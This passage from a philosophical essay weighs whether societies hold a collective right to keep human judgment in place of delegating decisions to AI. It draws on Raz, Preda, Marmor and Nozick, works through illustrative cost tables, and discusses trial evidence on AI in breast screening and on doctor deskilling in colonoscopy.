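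The right to vote is a precedent for a right that people cannot trade away. Raz (1995), in *Rights and Politics*, asks why a citizen may not sell her vote, and thinks that stopping her merely for her own good would be dubious paternalism. He argues that her right to vote also serves the common good of living under a democratic government. Everyone shares that good, including children who cannot vote, and a market in votes would undermine it. A defender of the collective right can explain in the same way why a patient cannot sign away the country's ability to check AI systems in return for a faster scan. But each citizen holds her own right to vote, so the precedent does not show that people can hold a right jointly.

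### Raz's three conditions

Raz set out the conditions for a collective right in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986):

1. An aspect of people's interests justifies holding somebody to be under a duty.
2. The interests are ones that individuals have, as members of a group, in a public good, and they have a right to that good because it serves those interests.
3. No single member's interest in the good is enough to justify the duty.

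Peter Jones, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on group rights, illustrates the idea with a city where heavy traffic makes walking dangerous and a network of walkways would make every pedestrian safer. The city has no duty to build the network for a single pedestrian, but the interests of all the pedestrians together may well be enough to create that duty. They would then have a joint right that none has separately. Jones uses the example to show that weak interests could add up to a duty, even if the people who share them have no organisation, culture or anything else in common. He does not insist that pedestrians have this right.

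That suits the case of retained judgment, because the people who may one day need an AI decision checked are largely unorganised. But philosophers have mostly discussed group rights in connection with nations, languages and minority cultures, so anyone applying Raz's conditions to delegation has little earlier work to build on.

### Whether the interest justifies a duty

Patients have at least two interests in retained judgment. The first is in having somebody catch an AI system's errors before the errors hurt them. The second is in living in a society that can still decide for itself whom to screen and how many false alarms to tolerate. If Yao is right, the second interest would remain even if the system never misread a scan.

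Avoiding a missed tumour is clearly a serious interest, but the interest in a society that can decide for itself is harder to weigh, because someone whose scans are always read correctly may never notice that nobody could have questioned the readings. Raz holds that people have moral interests as well as material ones, and that their moral interests can suffer without their knowing. A prejudiced society, for example, narrows everyone's options and threatens to make even its tolerant members complicit. He admits that the existence of such interests is controversial and does not defend it in the article. A defender who argues that the right would still hold if an AI system were flawless relies on the same controversial claim.

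The answer also depends on how demanding the duty is. The government could employ a few dozen radiologists to test the country's AI systems against their own readings, at little cost per patient. Requiring every hospital to reserve half its routine scans for juniors would cost much more, and some patients would wait longer for a diagnosis. The interest in catching errors probably justifies a duty to run the tests, but it may not justify a duty to reserve the scans. A right can ground some duties without grounding others, so defenders need to find only one duty that the interest supports. They can do this fairly easily, but a right that required only the tests would do little to slow delegation.

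The patient who wants a checkable report may also want it by tomorrow. Raz imagines a similar conflict, in which he owns shares worth millions in companies that pollute the air. His interest in continued pollution conflicts with everyone's interest in clean air, including his own. For Raz, a right marks how far an interest deserves protection when it conflicts with other interests, even if they belong to the same person. So the patient's wish for a quick report does not show that she lacks a right to a checkable one.

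### Whether retained judgment is a public good

Raz's second condition requires a public good. Pooled knowledge more or less qualifies, but a radiologist's time does not. Defenders can answer by separating the good from the work that produces it. A bricklayer building a walkway cannot build anything else that day, but everybody can still use the walkway. Similarly, the collective right would be a right to the assurance that somebody will catch a systematic error, however scarce radiologists' time is. A right to a second reading on request would be a separate, individual right.

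Raz's definition of a public good fits this fairly well. In *Right-Based Moralities* (1984), an essay he reworked as a chapter of the book, he calls a good public if nobody controls who benefits from it, except that each person controls his own share. Some goods are public only by accident, such as a town's water supply when the pipes do not let the company cut off single households. Others are public by nature, and Raz's examples include living in a tolerant or an educated society.

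An archive of scans is public only by accident, because its owner could start charging for access. The same is true of expert checking. If one company employed most of the remaining radiologists and sold their warnings to subscribers, the assurance they provide would no longer be public. On a literal reading of Raz's conditions, the collective right to it would then lapse just when people had most reason to claim it. A widespread ability to question decisions is more like an educated society, and no company could exclude people from its benefits. Defenders of the collective right therefore have a reason to want judgment spread widely, as Yao does, rather than concentrated in a national institute.

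### Adding up weak interests

No single patient's interest could justify making a country train radiologists, so the case for a collective right depends on how many people share that interest. Invented figures can illustrate this, although Raz does not put interests in money. Suppose a national team able to detect systematic errors costs €60 million a year, and each resident's interest in having it would justify others in spending €3. The combined interests would justify the duty in a country of thirty million people, where they add up to €90 million, but not in a country of ten million, where they add up to €30 million.

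The residents of the two countries have the same interest, yet only those of the larger country have a right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy confirms that Raz accepts this consequence. He holds that the size of the group affects both whether a right exists and how weighty it is.

A large population strengthens the claim to a good only if the cost of providing it does not grow with the number of people. The same team can oversee an AI system whether ten million people use it or thirty million, but each second reading on request adds its own cost. If a reading costs €40 and is worth €30 to the patient, having a million patients does not improve the case. Marmor (2001), in *Do We Have a Right to Common Goods?*, points out that few goods are perfectly public, since even a park becomes less pleasant as it fills up. The more each additional user raises a service's cost or makes it worse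 for others, the less a large population strengthens the claim to it.

Some philosophers, including the legal theorist Denise Réaume, object to adding up interests in this way. Many people value rights because they protect individuals from being sacrificed for a larger total benefit, and the standard complaint against utilitarianism is that it allows such sacrifices. If tiny interests can add up to a right, that right may allow them too. For example, a rule that reserved scans for juniors might benefit thirty million people slightly, while two hundred patients got their diagnoses too late. A defender of the right who simply added up the interests might have to side with the thirty million.

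Jones replies that numbers are hard to ignore altogether. When a linguistic minority claims public services in its own language, it would be odd to ignore how many speakers it has, given what the services cost. He also notes that people commonly accept a collective right only within the limits set by individual rights. A nation may govern itself, for example, but not by violating its citizens' human rights. A defender can likewise use the sum of small interests to justify public spending or training places, but never to justify withholding an AI reading from a patient who has no doctor to turn to. Accepting this limit does little to weaken the defender's position, because the rural clinic's use of AI contributes little to the erosion of judgment.

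A less familiar difficulty is that conveniences add up too. Suppose that keeping the national team in practice slightly delays everyone's results, at a cost of €2 a year to each resident. Across thirty million people, this adds €60 million and brings the total cost to €120 million. That exceeds the €90 million that the interests justified, so the right disappears, even though it was supposed to resist being traded away for convenience.

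Raz's account of duties offers a partial reply. In *Right-Based Moralities* he argues that a duty is a special kind of requirement, not just a very strong reason. In his example, he ought to let a neighbour who is locked out use his phone, but has no duty to. He does have a duty to saw off an overhanging branch this week, because he promised to, even though the phone call probably matters more. A minister who is under a duty therefore may not weigh it against each small saving, but the savings still count when people decide whether the duty exists. The right can therefore stop a government from delegating gradually, one budget at a time. It gives much less protection if AI becomes so useful that most people have a lasting reason to prefer it.

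### Preda's objection to shared interests

Preda (2013), in *Group rights and shared interests*, objects to the addition on different grounds. She takes Jones's earlier version of the walkway example, in which cyclists want a cycleway, and asks what sharing an interest is supposed to contribute.

Preda finds it implausible that sharing an interest makes the interest itself weightier. If many people want something, that may be better evidence that it is valuable, but it does not make it more valuable to any of them. She compares a shared interest to an orchestra in which everybody plays the same note, which makes the note louder but does not change it. If combining the interests did create a new and weightier one, it would belong to the group over and above its members, and the right based on it would be a corporate right.

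Alternatively, protecting a shared interest might just produce more of the same modest value. Preda grants that this can justify a duty, just as we may have to save many people from paralysis instead of saving one person's life. (Both harms in that comparison are very grave, so someone could accept it and still deny that slight inconveniences add up in the same way.) But the duty then comes before the right, because we first work out that the cyclists' combined interests are large enough to require a cycleway and only afterwards say that they have a right to one.

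The order of rights and duties matters because of an older dispute. Hart objected to Bentham's version of the interest theory that if a right-holder is merely someone who benefits from a duty, we could talk only about duties. Modern interest theorists reply that rights ground duties. Preda argues that a right based on a sum of interests cannot ground a duty, so Hart's objection applies again to collective rights.

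Raz's theory is attractive partly because it allows an old right to generate new duties when circumstances change. If the right to retained judgment is only another name for a duty to maintain two hundred training places, it gives no guidance once AI systems move from reading scans to choosing treatments, and someone has to work out the new duties from scratch.

Preda acknowledges that her criticism applies to how interest theorists justify rights in general. On Raz's definition, even a single person's interest grounds a right only if it is a sufficient reason for a duty, so we have to consider some duty before we know whether there is a right. An interest theorist who can accept this for individuals can probably accept it for groups. The pedestrians' interest in safety also exists before anyone thinks of walkways, and could later support a demand for slower traffic. Still, each new duty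 imposes its own burden, and a sum of weak interests may justify one duty but not the next. Preda's objection does not rule out the collective right, but it makes the right less useful as a source of new duties, which people will keep needing in the field of AI.

### Raz's own reservation

If the duty comes first, there may be a duty without any right. Raz himself sometimes accepted this. In the 1984 essay he discusses the good of living in a beautiful and prosperous town, in a tolerant and cultured society. This is in every inhabitant's interest, but people do not normally think it gives any of them a right to such a society. On his theory, this is because one person's interest is not enough to impose the duty. He is still inclined to say that the government has a duty to pursue these goals. The published abstract of the later chapter, also called *Right-Based Moralities* (1986), states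 more generally that some fundamental moral duties do not derive from rights.

A society's ability to check and reverse its decisions resembles the goods on Raz's list. A government might have a duty to maintain it even though no citizen has a right to it.

Defenders can reply that Raz's reservation concerns what one person can claim. He bases the government's duty on everyone's interests in an inherently public good, where no single person's interest would be enough. These are nearly his own conditions for a collective right. But he also bases the duty on the fact that governments are special institutions with particular functions and limited powers. Without that fact, the interests may not be enough to justify the duty, and they would not automatically give a private hospital the same duty. The version of the right closest to Raz's text is a claim on the state, which would then have to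 decide what to require of hospitals. Whether the right could also bind the people who hold it is a separate dispute.

In the 1995 article, Raz does not repeat the point about governments, but he denies that concern for people always takes the form of rights. Nobody has a right to have friends or to be loved, though these matter a great deal. Even when he uses clean air as an example, he adds that he is only assuming people have a right to it.

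Defenders can also draw on the article's account of what Raz calls a framing good, which is a precondition for an adequate range of other goods in a society. A culture that respects property is one, because most economic life depends on it. The capacity to check decisions is plausibly another, since courts, insurers and regulators all need somebody who can tell a sound decision from a bad one. If so, losing it would be much more serious than losing one medical skill.

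But Raz thinks that other framing goods can replace the ones a society has, and that common goods change constantly, rarely with catastrophic results. He sees no general reason to keep these goods out of ordinary politics. If AI systems from rival developers could reliably catch one another's errors, a country might have replaced one framing good with another. In that case, the importance of the capacity would not give anyone a right to keep it in its present form.

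### Which goods people can have rights to

Réaume doubts that Raz's test of a public good identifies the goods that only groups can claim. Clean air is a public good, but each person breathes it separately, and a factory owner who poisons it arguably wrongs each resident individually. She argues that the goods that only a group can have a right to are participatory goods, which a person can enjoy only if others enjoy them too, such as a friendship, a team game or a lively party.

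The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron reached a related conclusion in *Can communal goods be human rights?* (1987), which appeared when people were beginning to claim peace and economic development as human rights. According to Marmor, Waldron holds that individuals cannot have a right to communal goods because these goods have worth only for the members of a group considered together. Marmor thinks this confuses the good with the people who benefit from it. At a lively party, for example, the liveliness belongs to the party, but each guest benefits as an individual, even though none could have the party alone.

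Retained judgment helps protect individuals from error, and it also lets people judge together. A warning that an AI system misses certain tumours helps each patient separately, as clean air does. Doctors arguing over a difficult scan, or citizens debating whom to screen, are doing something none of them could do alone, like people holding a party. On Réaume's view, each individual could have a right to the protection from error, and only the practice of judging together would require a group right. Jones points out that this does not rule out group rights to other things, such as safe walkways. But a defender who talks only about medical errors has not yet explained why the right should be collective.

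A right to a participatory good places a burden on others, because somebody has to participate. Réaume thinks it would be too onerous to make reluctant people speak a minority language to keep it alive, so she limits such rights to claims against outsiders. Marmor argues that people can enjoy a culture together only if they share an appreciation of it, so a right to the culture would put others under a duty to value it. He thinks such a duty is possible in principle but morally unacceptable, because adults should choose their own values. A right to live among people who care about thinking for themselves would face the same difficulty.

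Marmor avoids this difficulty by distinguishing a right to a good from a right to the conditions in which it can flourish. A minority can claim state money for schools without claiming that anybody must love its culture. A defender of retained judgment could similarly claim training places, open archives and enough time for reviewers to disagree with the machine, none of which requires anyone to enjoy thinking. Marmor also allows that once a common good exists, people may have a right to a fair share of it. If a capital city has a working second-reading service, patients in the provinces may have a claim to use it, even if nobody had a right to have it set up.

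Marmor's solution no longer works once a practice has died. He thinks nobody has a right to Yiddish culture, because no distinct minority in any liberal country still practises it, and a right to it would have to be a right to the culture itself. By the same reasoning, a claim to the conditions for radiological judgment would lapse once nobody was left to exercise that judgment, so defenders would need to press the claim while there were still radiologists.

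Morauta (2005), in *Rights and Participatory Goods*, denies that participatory goods belong to groups alone. He describes Stephen, a tired jazz musician who would much rather stay at home. Stephen plays because of his obligations to his trio and his record label, and the improvisation is a success. So a duty to take part in a joint activity does not always spoil it, and another member of the trio could have an individual right that Stephen take part. Morauta calls this an actualization right, meaning a right that the activity actually happen. He concedes that such rights may be fairly rare. For instance, one person's interest in speaking her native language probably does not justify making others speak it with her.

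He thinks a weaker, conditional right is much more common. A person has a conditional right to a participatory good if she may take part whenever enough others choose to, although none of them is obliged to. Most people have conditional rights to speak their language, play team games and spend time with their friends.

Conditional rights are easy to justify, but they would not stop the erosion. A junior doctor could have a right to discuss scans with any willing senior colleague, but every senior colleague could still delegate the work to AI. Only an actualization right would keep the discussion going. Stephen's case suggests that such a right might be plausible when someone has taken on obligations to particular people, as he had. A senior radiologist at a teaching hospital has also done this, unlike a member of the public who asks a chatbot for advice.

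Morauta shows that nothing in the structure of these goods prevents an individual from having a right to them. Jones accepts this and thinks the real reason for making the right collective is moral: people who are equal should have it together. If a single citizen had a right that her nation govern itself, the others would live under self-government because she was entitled to it, and she would have a standing over their lives that they lacked. It would be equally strange for one patient to be entitled to a national training system on her own account while other patients merely benefited from it.

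### Individual rights as an alternative

Preda proposes instead that each person has a right of her own. She compares holding something jointly to several people lifting a heavy piece of furniture, where each person's effort is necessary. If cyclists held their right in that way, it would end when one of them left the city, and newcomers would have no part in it. She thinks it more plausible that each cyclist has a more basic right, such as a right to a share of public resources, and that this right requires the city to provide for cycling only when enough people have the same claim.

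The equivalent in medicine might be each patient's right to contest a decision about her own treatment. Once enough patients had that right, the government would have to make sure someone was competent to hear their challenges. This version also answers Preda's complaint about order, because the basic right would come before the duty to train anyone.

Jones does not think changing membership is much of a problem. Cultural and linguistic groups change all the time, and he suggests we may have to get used to right-holders that do the same. The content of the right stays reasonably continuous as long as the members' interests do. That seems correct for patients, since a health service can work out what it should maintain without a list of names. But accepting this means giving up the comparison with the furniture, because no particular patient is necessary.

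Individual rights also have a weakness, because they protect the capacity for human judgment only as long as people use them, and most patients never contest anything. A health ministry could satisfy every complainant with one overworked panel while the profession behind it disappeared. Raz's treatment of the vote suggests combining the two approaches. Each patient would have her own right to contest a decision, and the common good would explain why she may not sell it and why the state must keep it meaningful. This would secure much of what defenders of a collective right want without having to settle how people can hold a right jointly.

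### The corporate answer

The people who lose most from the end of training are future patients, some of whom are not yet born. This is a difficulty for a right held jointly by the individuals who now share an interest. Raz's account allows other people's interests to count to some extent. Journalists have a right to protect their sources partly because the public needs the information, and the needs of future patients could similarly support a right that present patients hold. But Morauta reads Raz as saying that outside interests can affect only how much weight a right has, and that the holder's own interest must be enough to establish it.

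A corporate right avoids this difficulty because its holder outlives its members. In his interest-based account of such rights, Dwight Newman distinguishes a set of people, which becomes a different set whenever somebody joins or leaves, from a collectivity, which stays the same. A collectivity is committed to certain values and has a structure that defines its membership, and its interests are whatever makes its own life go better. Newman's examples include churches, business corporations and hockey teams. A medical profession would probably qualify and a nation might, but the people who may one day need a scan checked would not.

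The philosopher Michael Hartney objects that only the lives of individual human beings have ultimate value. Groups matter because of what they contribute to those lives, and he concludes that moral rights can belong only to individuals. In a passage that Corlett quotes in *The Problem of Collective Moral Rights* (1994), Hartney explains that his claim is about where value comes from, not whether groups are real. Even if a group is something more than its members, it may have no value apart from their well-being.

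Most of Hartney's opponents accept that premise. Raz holds that things are good or bad ultimately because of what they contribute to human life, and his collective right rests entirely on the standing of the individuals who share it, so Hartney's argument does little to undermine it. Newman also accepts the premise and builds it into his theory as two restrictions. A group's claims on its members must serve the members' interests, and the group must not act without regard for the well-being of outsiders. Michel Seymour is one of the few who reject the premise. In *Individual and Collective Rights*, he complains that moral individualism works like a religious principle in the arguments of Raz and Jones, and he sees no conceptual difficulty in attributing rights to peoples as corporate groups.

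On the corporate view, it is hard to identify a suitable holder for a right to retained judgment. A nation includes the patients and lasts long enough, but it is not obvious that it has an interest in radiological judgment beyond the interests of its residents. Jones's example of an interest that belongs first to a group is a football club's interest in winning, which a member shares even when the club drops him from the team. Patients, by contrast, would have an interest in having errors caught whether or not they belonged to any group.

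A profession is more like the football club. It has entry requirements, standards and a body of skill to pass on, and its interest in continuing to exercise judgment is easy to describe. But patients don't belong to the profession. A college of radiologists with a right to go on reading scans could use that right to protect its members' incomes against a system that read scans better. The college would also be the best-informed party in any dispute about whether the system was better.

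## The view that delegation should be left to individual choice

Any rule that limits delegation to AI so that people such as radiologists stay in practice will eventually prevent someone from following advice she would rather take. She might be a patient who is content with an AI reading of her scan, or a retired teacher who lets an AI system choose her investments because the subject bores her. Defenders of individual choice argue that people have always followed advice they could not check, from doctors, priests and relatives, and that deciding whom to trust is part of running one's own life. In their view, someone who must form her own judgment before she may act on another's has lost some control over her life, even if the exercise is good for her.

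This argument defends delegation by individuals better than delegation by organisations. A hospital that buys an AI system, or a benefits office that uses one to assess claims, is deciding how to treat other people. To defend organisations too, supporters of the view need a broader argument about what follows when many people each do something they are entitled to do.

### The Chamberlain argument

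The best-known version comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick (1938–2002). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he held that the only legitimate state is a minimal one, limited to protecting rights of life, liberty, property and contract.

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, asks readers to imagine whatever distribution of wealth they think just. The basketball star Wilt Chamberlain then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from every ticket to his team's home games. Over a season a million people happily pay, and he ends up with $250,000, more than anyone else has. Nozick asks how the new distribution could be unjust. The spectators were entitled to their money under the original distribution and chose to spend it this way, while people who stayed at home still have their own shares. A government that wanted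 to preserve the original distribution would have to keep interfering, by forbidding such payments or by repeatedly taking the money back.

The hospital example follows the same pattern. In D1, a country trains two hundred radiologists a year. Hospitals and patients then choose AI readings one at a time until the country has hardly any radiologists, which is D2, though nobody has taken anything from anyone. To keep training two hundred a year, the government would have to intervene again with each new product.

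The comparison is weakest for people who took no part. The Fraser Institute's *How Liberty Upsets Patterns* (2023), a sympathetic account, points out that those who don't care about basketball keep the same shares as before. But when the last radiologist retires, a patient who wants a human to read her scan loses that option, even though she has as much money as before.

In *Robert Nozick and Wilt Chamberlain*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen made a similar objection to the original case. In a passage that the blog Philosophy, et cetera (2005) quotes, he argues that what a person can do with his share depends partly on what others have, so third parties, "including the as yet unborn", may have an interest against the contract.

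Nozick discusses the harm that voluntary trade may do to others in a footnote and returns to it a hundred pages later, though Crooked Timber's *Locke + Nozick = Locke* (2016) says he does not address it. He imagines twenty-six women and twenty-six men who want to marry and who all rank the other sex in the same order. The top pair marry, which removes them from everyone else's options, and each pair below does the same until the last two can only marry each other or stay single. Nozick thinks the last pair still marry voluntarily, because everyone above them acted within their rights. He also denies that four men who propose to the same woman should get a vote on her answer, however much it affects them. On this reasoning, the patient has lost an option that depended on the cooperation of other people, who were free to withhold it.

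The answer works only if they were free to withhold it. Nozick accepts that some ways of affecting other people violate their rights. The third party in his example has no complaint because he had no claim on anyone's holdings before the payment. Defenders of a collective right say that patients did have a claim before the first hospital delegated. If so, the hospitals were not merely using what was theirs. The Chamberlain argument cannot settle whether patients had such a claim, but it does show that the size of the final loss does not prove that somebody was wronged. Defenders of the right therefore have to establish the patients' claim independently of that loss.

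The philosopher Gordon Barnes extends the point about externalities. He argues that one Chamberlain may do no harm, but many similar deals over many years might, and principles of justice have to govern whole societies over long periods. Rodgers and Rodgers (2017) reply in *Wilt Chamberlain Redux* that libertarians already have a limit for such cases. Nozick adapts John Locke's condition that acquiring property must not worsen the situation of others, and he seems to apply it to transfers too, so a long series of exchanges that each look permissible could violate it. The libertarian Eric Mack proposes an "anti-disablement constraint", which forbids people from using even legitimate holdings in ways that severely nullify someone else's capacity to bring her talents and energies to bear on the world.

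The liberty argument therefore holds despite externalities, as long as they stay below that limit. A patient who has an accurate AI report and nobody to dispute it has lost an option, but she can still run her life. People who could not contest any decision about their work, credit or medical treatment would be much closer to the limit. Rodgers and Rodgers expect markets to stay within it, and point to the economic histories that Mack cites on property and prosperity. But the growth of wealth under private property is poor evidence about what happens when people stop exercising judgment. It is also unclear whom the limit would bind if eighty hospitals had each caused an equal share of the damage.

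### Skills that societies have let go

Defenders of individual choice also doubt that the loss of human judgment would be so bad. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make learners forgetful and give them only the appearance of wisdom. Writing did replace much of what people used to memorise, but Kallel and El Louadi argue that it extended memory more than it weakened it. Printing spread general knowledge, and calculators raised what people expect of mathematicians. Because so many predictions of mental decline have failed, these defenders would give any new one a lower probability before examining the evidence for it.

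It is also hard to predict which skills will replace the old ones. Kallel and El Louadi expect AI to take over the recall of facts and routine procedures most readily, causal understanding less readily, and the ability to frame problems and evaluate a machine's output least readily. A radiologist might lose her ability to spot tumours but become much better at deciding when to distrust a report, so counting only the lost skill would overstate the damage.

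In their position paper *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) agree that earlier aids mostly reorganised mental work but, like Kallel and El Louadi, think AI differs because it can take over the reasoning too. They cite research on automation bias, in which people who rely too heavily on automated recommendations get worse at detecting errors. They worry about unstructured delegation, but would accept the loss of some skills if people kept responsibility for evaluating the results.

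Judgment differs from arithmetic because people use it to notice that a delegation is going badly and to reverse it. Somebody who has forgotten long division can still check one calculator against another, and a country that regretted the decline of mental arithmetic could put it back on the school timetable. People who give up judgment may also lose the means of discovering that this was a mistake.

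But perhaps only a few people need to keep the skill. Hardly anyone can test the circuits in a calculator, yet the rest of us can still rely on calculators. Suppose a country employs 20 radiologists, each of whom rereads 1,500 randomly chosen scans a year without seeing the AI report. If the system misses a visible tumour in one scan in 2,000, their 30,000 scans will contain about 15 misses, which should be enough to reveal the problem. The same team would be enough whether the country performed a million scans a year or fifty million.

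The team could easily miss a rare fault. A fault that affects one scan in 100,000, perhaps because of an unusual scanner, has only about a one-in-four chance of appearing in the team's sample in any year. In a country with fifty million scans a year, it would affect 500 patients annually. A local doctor who knew the patient and could read the scan might catch one of these cases, but this arrangement would leave few such doctors.

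The specialists also need successors. If careers last thirty years, a team of 20 needs only two recruits every three years. This costs little but leaves the country dependent on very few people. And the specialists could not supply the widespread judgment about goals that Yao wants to preserve.

Somebody must also pay for the team, and every hospital would prefer that others did. A strict follower of Nozick could not support funding it from taxes, because that would go beyond the minimal state. A more moderate defender of individual choice can accept a small tax that leaves everyone free to delegate. This makes the liberty argument less pure, but it deals much better with the risk of losing the ability to check AI.

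### When some firms gain from the loss

Premise 4 holds that no one would choose to lose the shared capacity, but some might. In the example of the hundred firms, each firm that delegates saves 10, and every firm loses 0.3 in judgment as a result. If 30 of the firms get no benefit from the shared capacity, perhaps because a computer can verify all their work at once, they gain 10 by delegating and lose nothing when others delegate.

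| Arrangement | Each of the 30 | Each of the 70 | All firms together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone delegates | 10 | −20 | −1,100 |
| Only the 30 delegate | 10 | −9 | −330 |
| Nobody delegates | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody delegates, and the 70 compensate the 30 | 11 | −4.7 | 0 |

A ban would raise the total by 1,100, but each of the 30 firms would lose 10. Universal delegation is therefore no longer a coordination failure. The coordination view also loses its most attractive feature, which was that a regulator could justify the ban to each firm by that firm's own interests. The regulator needs a further principle, for instance that the policy with the larger total should be chosen, and the 30 firms have no obvious reason to accept that principle.

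Compensation could again make restraint benefit every firm. If the 70 firms paid about 4.7 each, the 30 could receive 11 each, slightly more than they gain by delegating. But it is hard to work out whom to pay, because all 100 firms delegate when left alone, so their behaviour does not show which ones depend on the shared capacity. Any of the 70 could claim to be one of the 30 and collect 11 instead of paying 4.7.

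Nozick discusses a similar group, people who refuse to join a charitable scheme whether or not others give. He writes that they are not free riders because "they don't care about the ride at all", and that forcing them to contribute would not make everyone better off. He would let people who are willing to give sign a contract that binds each of them only if the others join.

If the 70 signed such a contract to hold back and left the 30 alone, each of the 70 would end at −9 instead of −20. That would secure 770 of the 1,100 units at stake without compelling any firm that has nothing to gain. Securing the other 330 would require stopping the 30 too, which would give the 70 a total gain of 630 and the 30 a total loss of 300.

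But the contract would be harder to arrange than Nozick's charity. He expects little free-riding among donors because each donation helps a particular recipient, whatever other people do. When a firm holds back, the benefit is spread thinly over 70 firms, so most of it goes to others. If the contract takes effect when 69 have signed, the last firm ends at 0.7 if it stays out and at −9 if it joins. Requiring all 70 signatures removes the incentive to stay out, but then one stubborn or mistaken firm can block the agreement.

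Disagreement weakens the case for the collective right less, because that right never depended on everyone gaining. The 30 have no interest in the shared capacity, so the right would belong to the 70, and the 30 would owe them a duty. This fits Raz's definition, because the duty falls on other people. But defenders of the right could no longer tell the 30 that the limit protects a good they share. They would have to show that the interests of the 70 outweigh the freedom and savings of firms that get nothing in return.

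A person can benefit from the capacity without caring about it. On Raz's theory, a patient who says she doesn't mind losing the radiologists could still have the right, whereas defenders of individual choice would take her at her word.

### What restraint costs patients

In the example, a firm that holds back from delegating gives up 10 units, which might just be money. In medicine, the loss might be in accuracy, which would harm particular patients.

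The best numbers come from a Swedish trial of breast screening. Jessie Gommers of Radboud University Medical Centre and colleagues randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading without AI, as HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, according to epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026). At those rates, AI-supported screening would identify 67 more of every 1,000 women with breast cancer.

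The trial's main outcome was less decisive. Researchers counted interval cancers, which are found after a clear result and before the next screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. That is about 210 fewer per million women screened with AI, but the margin of error runs from roughly 620 fewer to 320 more. The trial therefore shows that AI support was not appreciably worse on this measure, but does not establish whether it was better. Some of the additional cancers found at screening might also never have caused harm.

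A British study shows more directly who might be harmed by limiting delegation. Digital Health's *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer* (2026) reports that the AI system detected 25% of the cancers that had emerged between apparently healthy scans. A woman with one of these cancers could ask a hospital to run her old scan through the system and learn that it would have flagged the tumour. The people who may suffer in twenty years because nobody can check the system can't yet be identified. Their interests are no less important, but a policy of restraint is much harder to defend to the woman when the people it protects are unknown. Still, a flag is not yet a diagnosis, and the study found that a third expert had to settle disagreements more often when one of the two readers was an AI system.

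The Swedish trial measured AI support and the British study paired an AI reader with a human, so neither tested a choice between human judgment and AI alone. They measured how much is lost by refusing AI, but many defenders of retained judgment want people to use AI and remain able to overrule it.

Overruling an AI system also has a downside when the system is better than the person. A separate epocrates summary describes a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which collaboration with AI improved results when people outperformed the model and worsened them when the model was better. Medical Economics cites a review of 52 clinical studies that found teams of physicians and AI did no better than medical AI alone.

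For example, suppose an AI system makes 200 mistakes in 10,000 cases, and a reviewer catches half of them. If she also wrongly overturns 3% of the 9,800 correct decisions, she removes 100 mistakes but adds 294, so the total rises to 394. She reduces the number of mistakes only if she wrongly overturns less than about 1% of the correct decisions. As the system improves, she has fewer mistakes to catch and more correct decisions that she could wrongly overturn.

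Delegation itself may cause part of the problem. Medical Economics names two causes: experts' distrust of algorithms and the loss of skill as physicians come to rely on AI. Practice might help with the loss of skill, which would make some of this evidence an argument for training. It would probably do less to reduce distrust, since that is strongest among highly trained experts.

People do not always lose much by forgoing AI, however. The UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays does not speed up lung cancer* describes a trial of more than 93,000 X-rays in which using AI to move suspicious images up the queue did not speed up diagnosis. Only 477 CT scans took place within the recommended 72 hours, so patients were mainly waiting for the next stage of care. Patients would have lost little if their hospital had declined to buy this system.

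The drawbacks of limiting delegation also depend on what the rule requires. A junior doctor could read a scan, record her opinion and only then see the AI report, which would guide the final decision unless a senior colleague found a good reason to depart from it. The patient would still benefit from the system's accuracy and the junior would get her practice, though the hospital would pay for her time and some results would arrive later. A rule that gave a less accurate doctor the last word in every case would do much more harm, and the harm would fall on patients whose tumours were missed.

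## Whether the shared capacity is shrinking and whether people want to keep it

Much of the argument so far rests on the assumption that delegation weakens a society's capacity for judgment. Researchers have started to measure this effect, but mostly in individuals, because a doctor is much easier to test than a health system. Individual skill and collective capacity don't always decline together. A country's radiologists could all get slightly worse at reading scans and still easily catch a faulty AI system, or they could all keep their skills while the country stopped training new radiologists.

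### Doctors who work with AI every day

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting adenomas. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 points with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

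These doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average, so they are very unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI support become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, the doctors' attention declined more than their knowledge, and it might recover quickly.

Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been busier or seen different patients. One of the study's figures supports this suspicion. In the second period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the patients they examined *with* AI, also less than the 28.4% they had found earlier without it. That second difference could be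 due to chance, but one would not expect it if the only change was that doctors had become dependent on a helpful tool.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of patients before they had AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. Their remaining gain mostly disappears once the analysis allows for which doctors did the examinations. Three of the weaker performers did very few in the last phase.

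Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors who no longer had AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients. The harm may therefore be real but temporary. But the Norwegian trial does not rule out a lasting loss nearly as large as the Polish one, because its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes anything between a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%.

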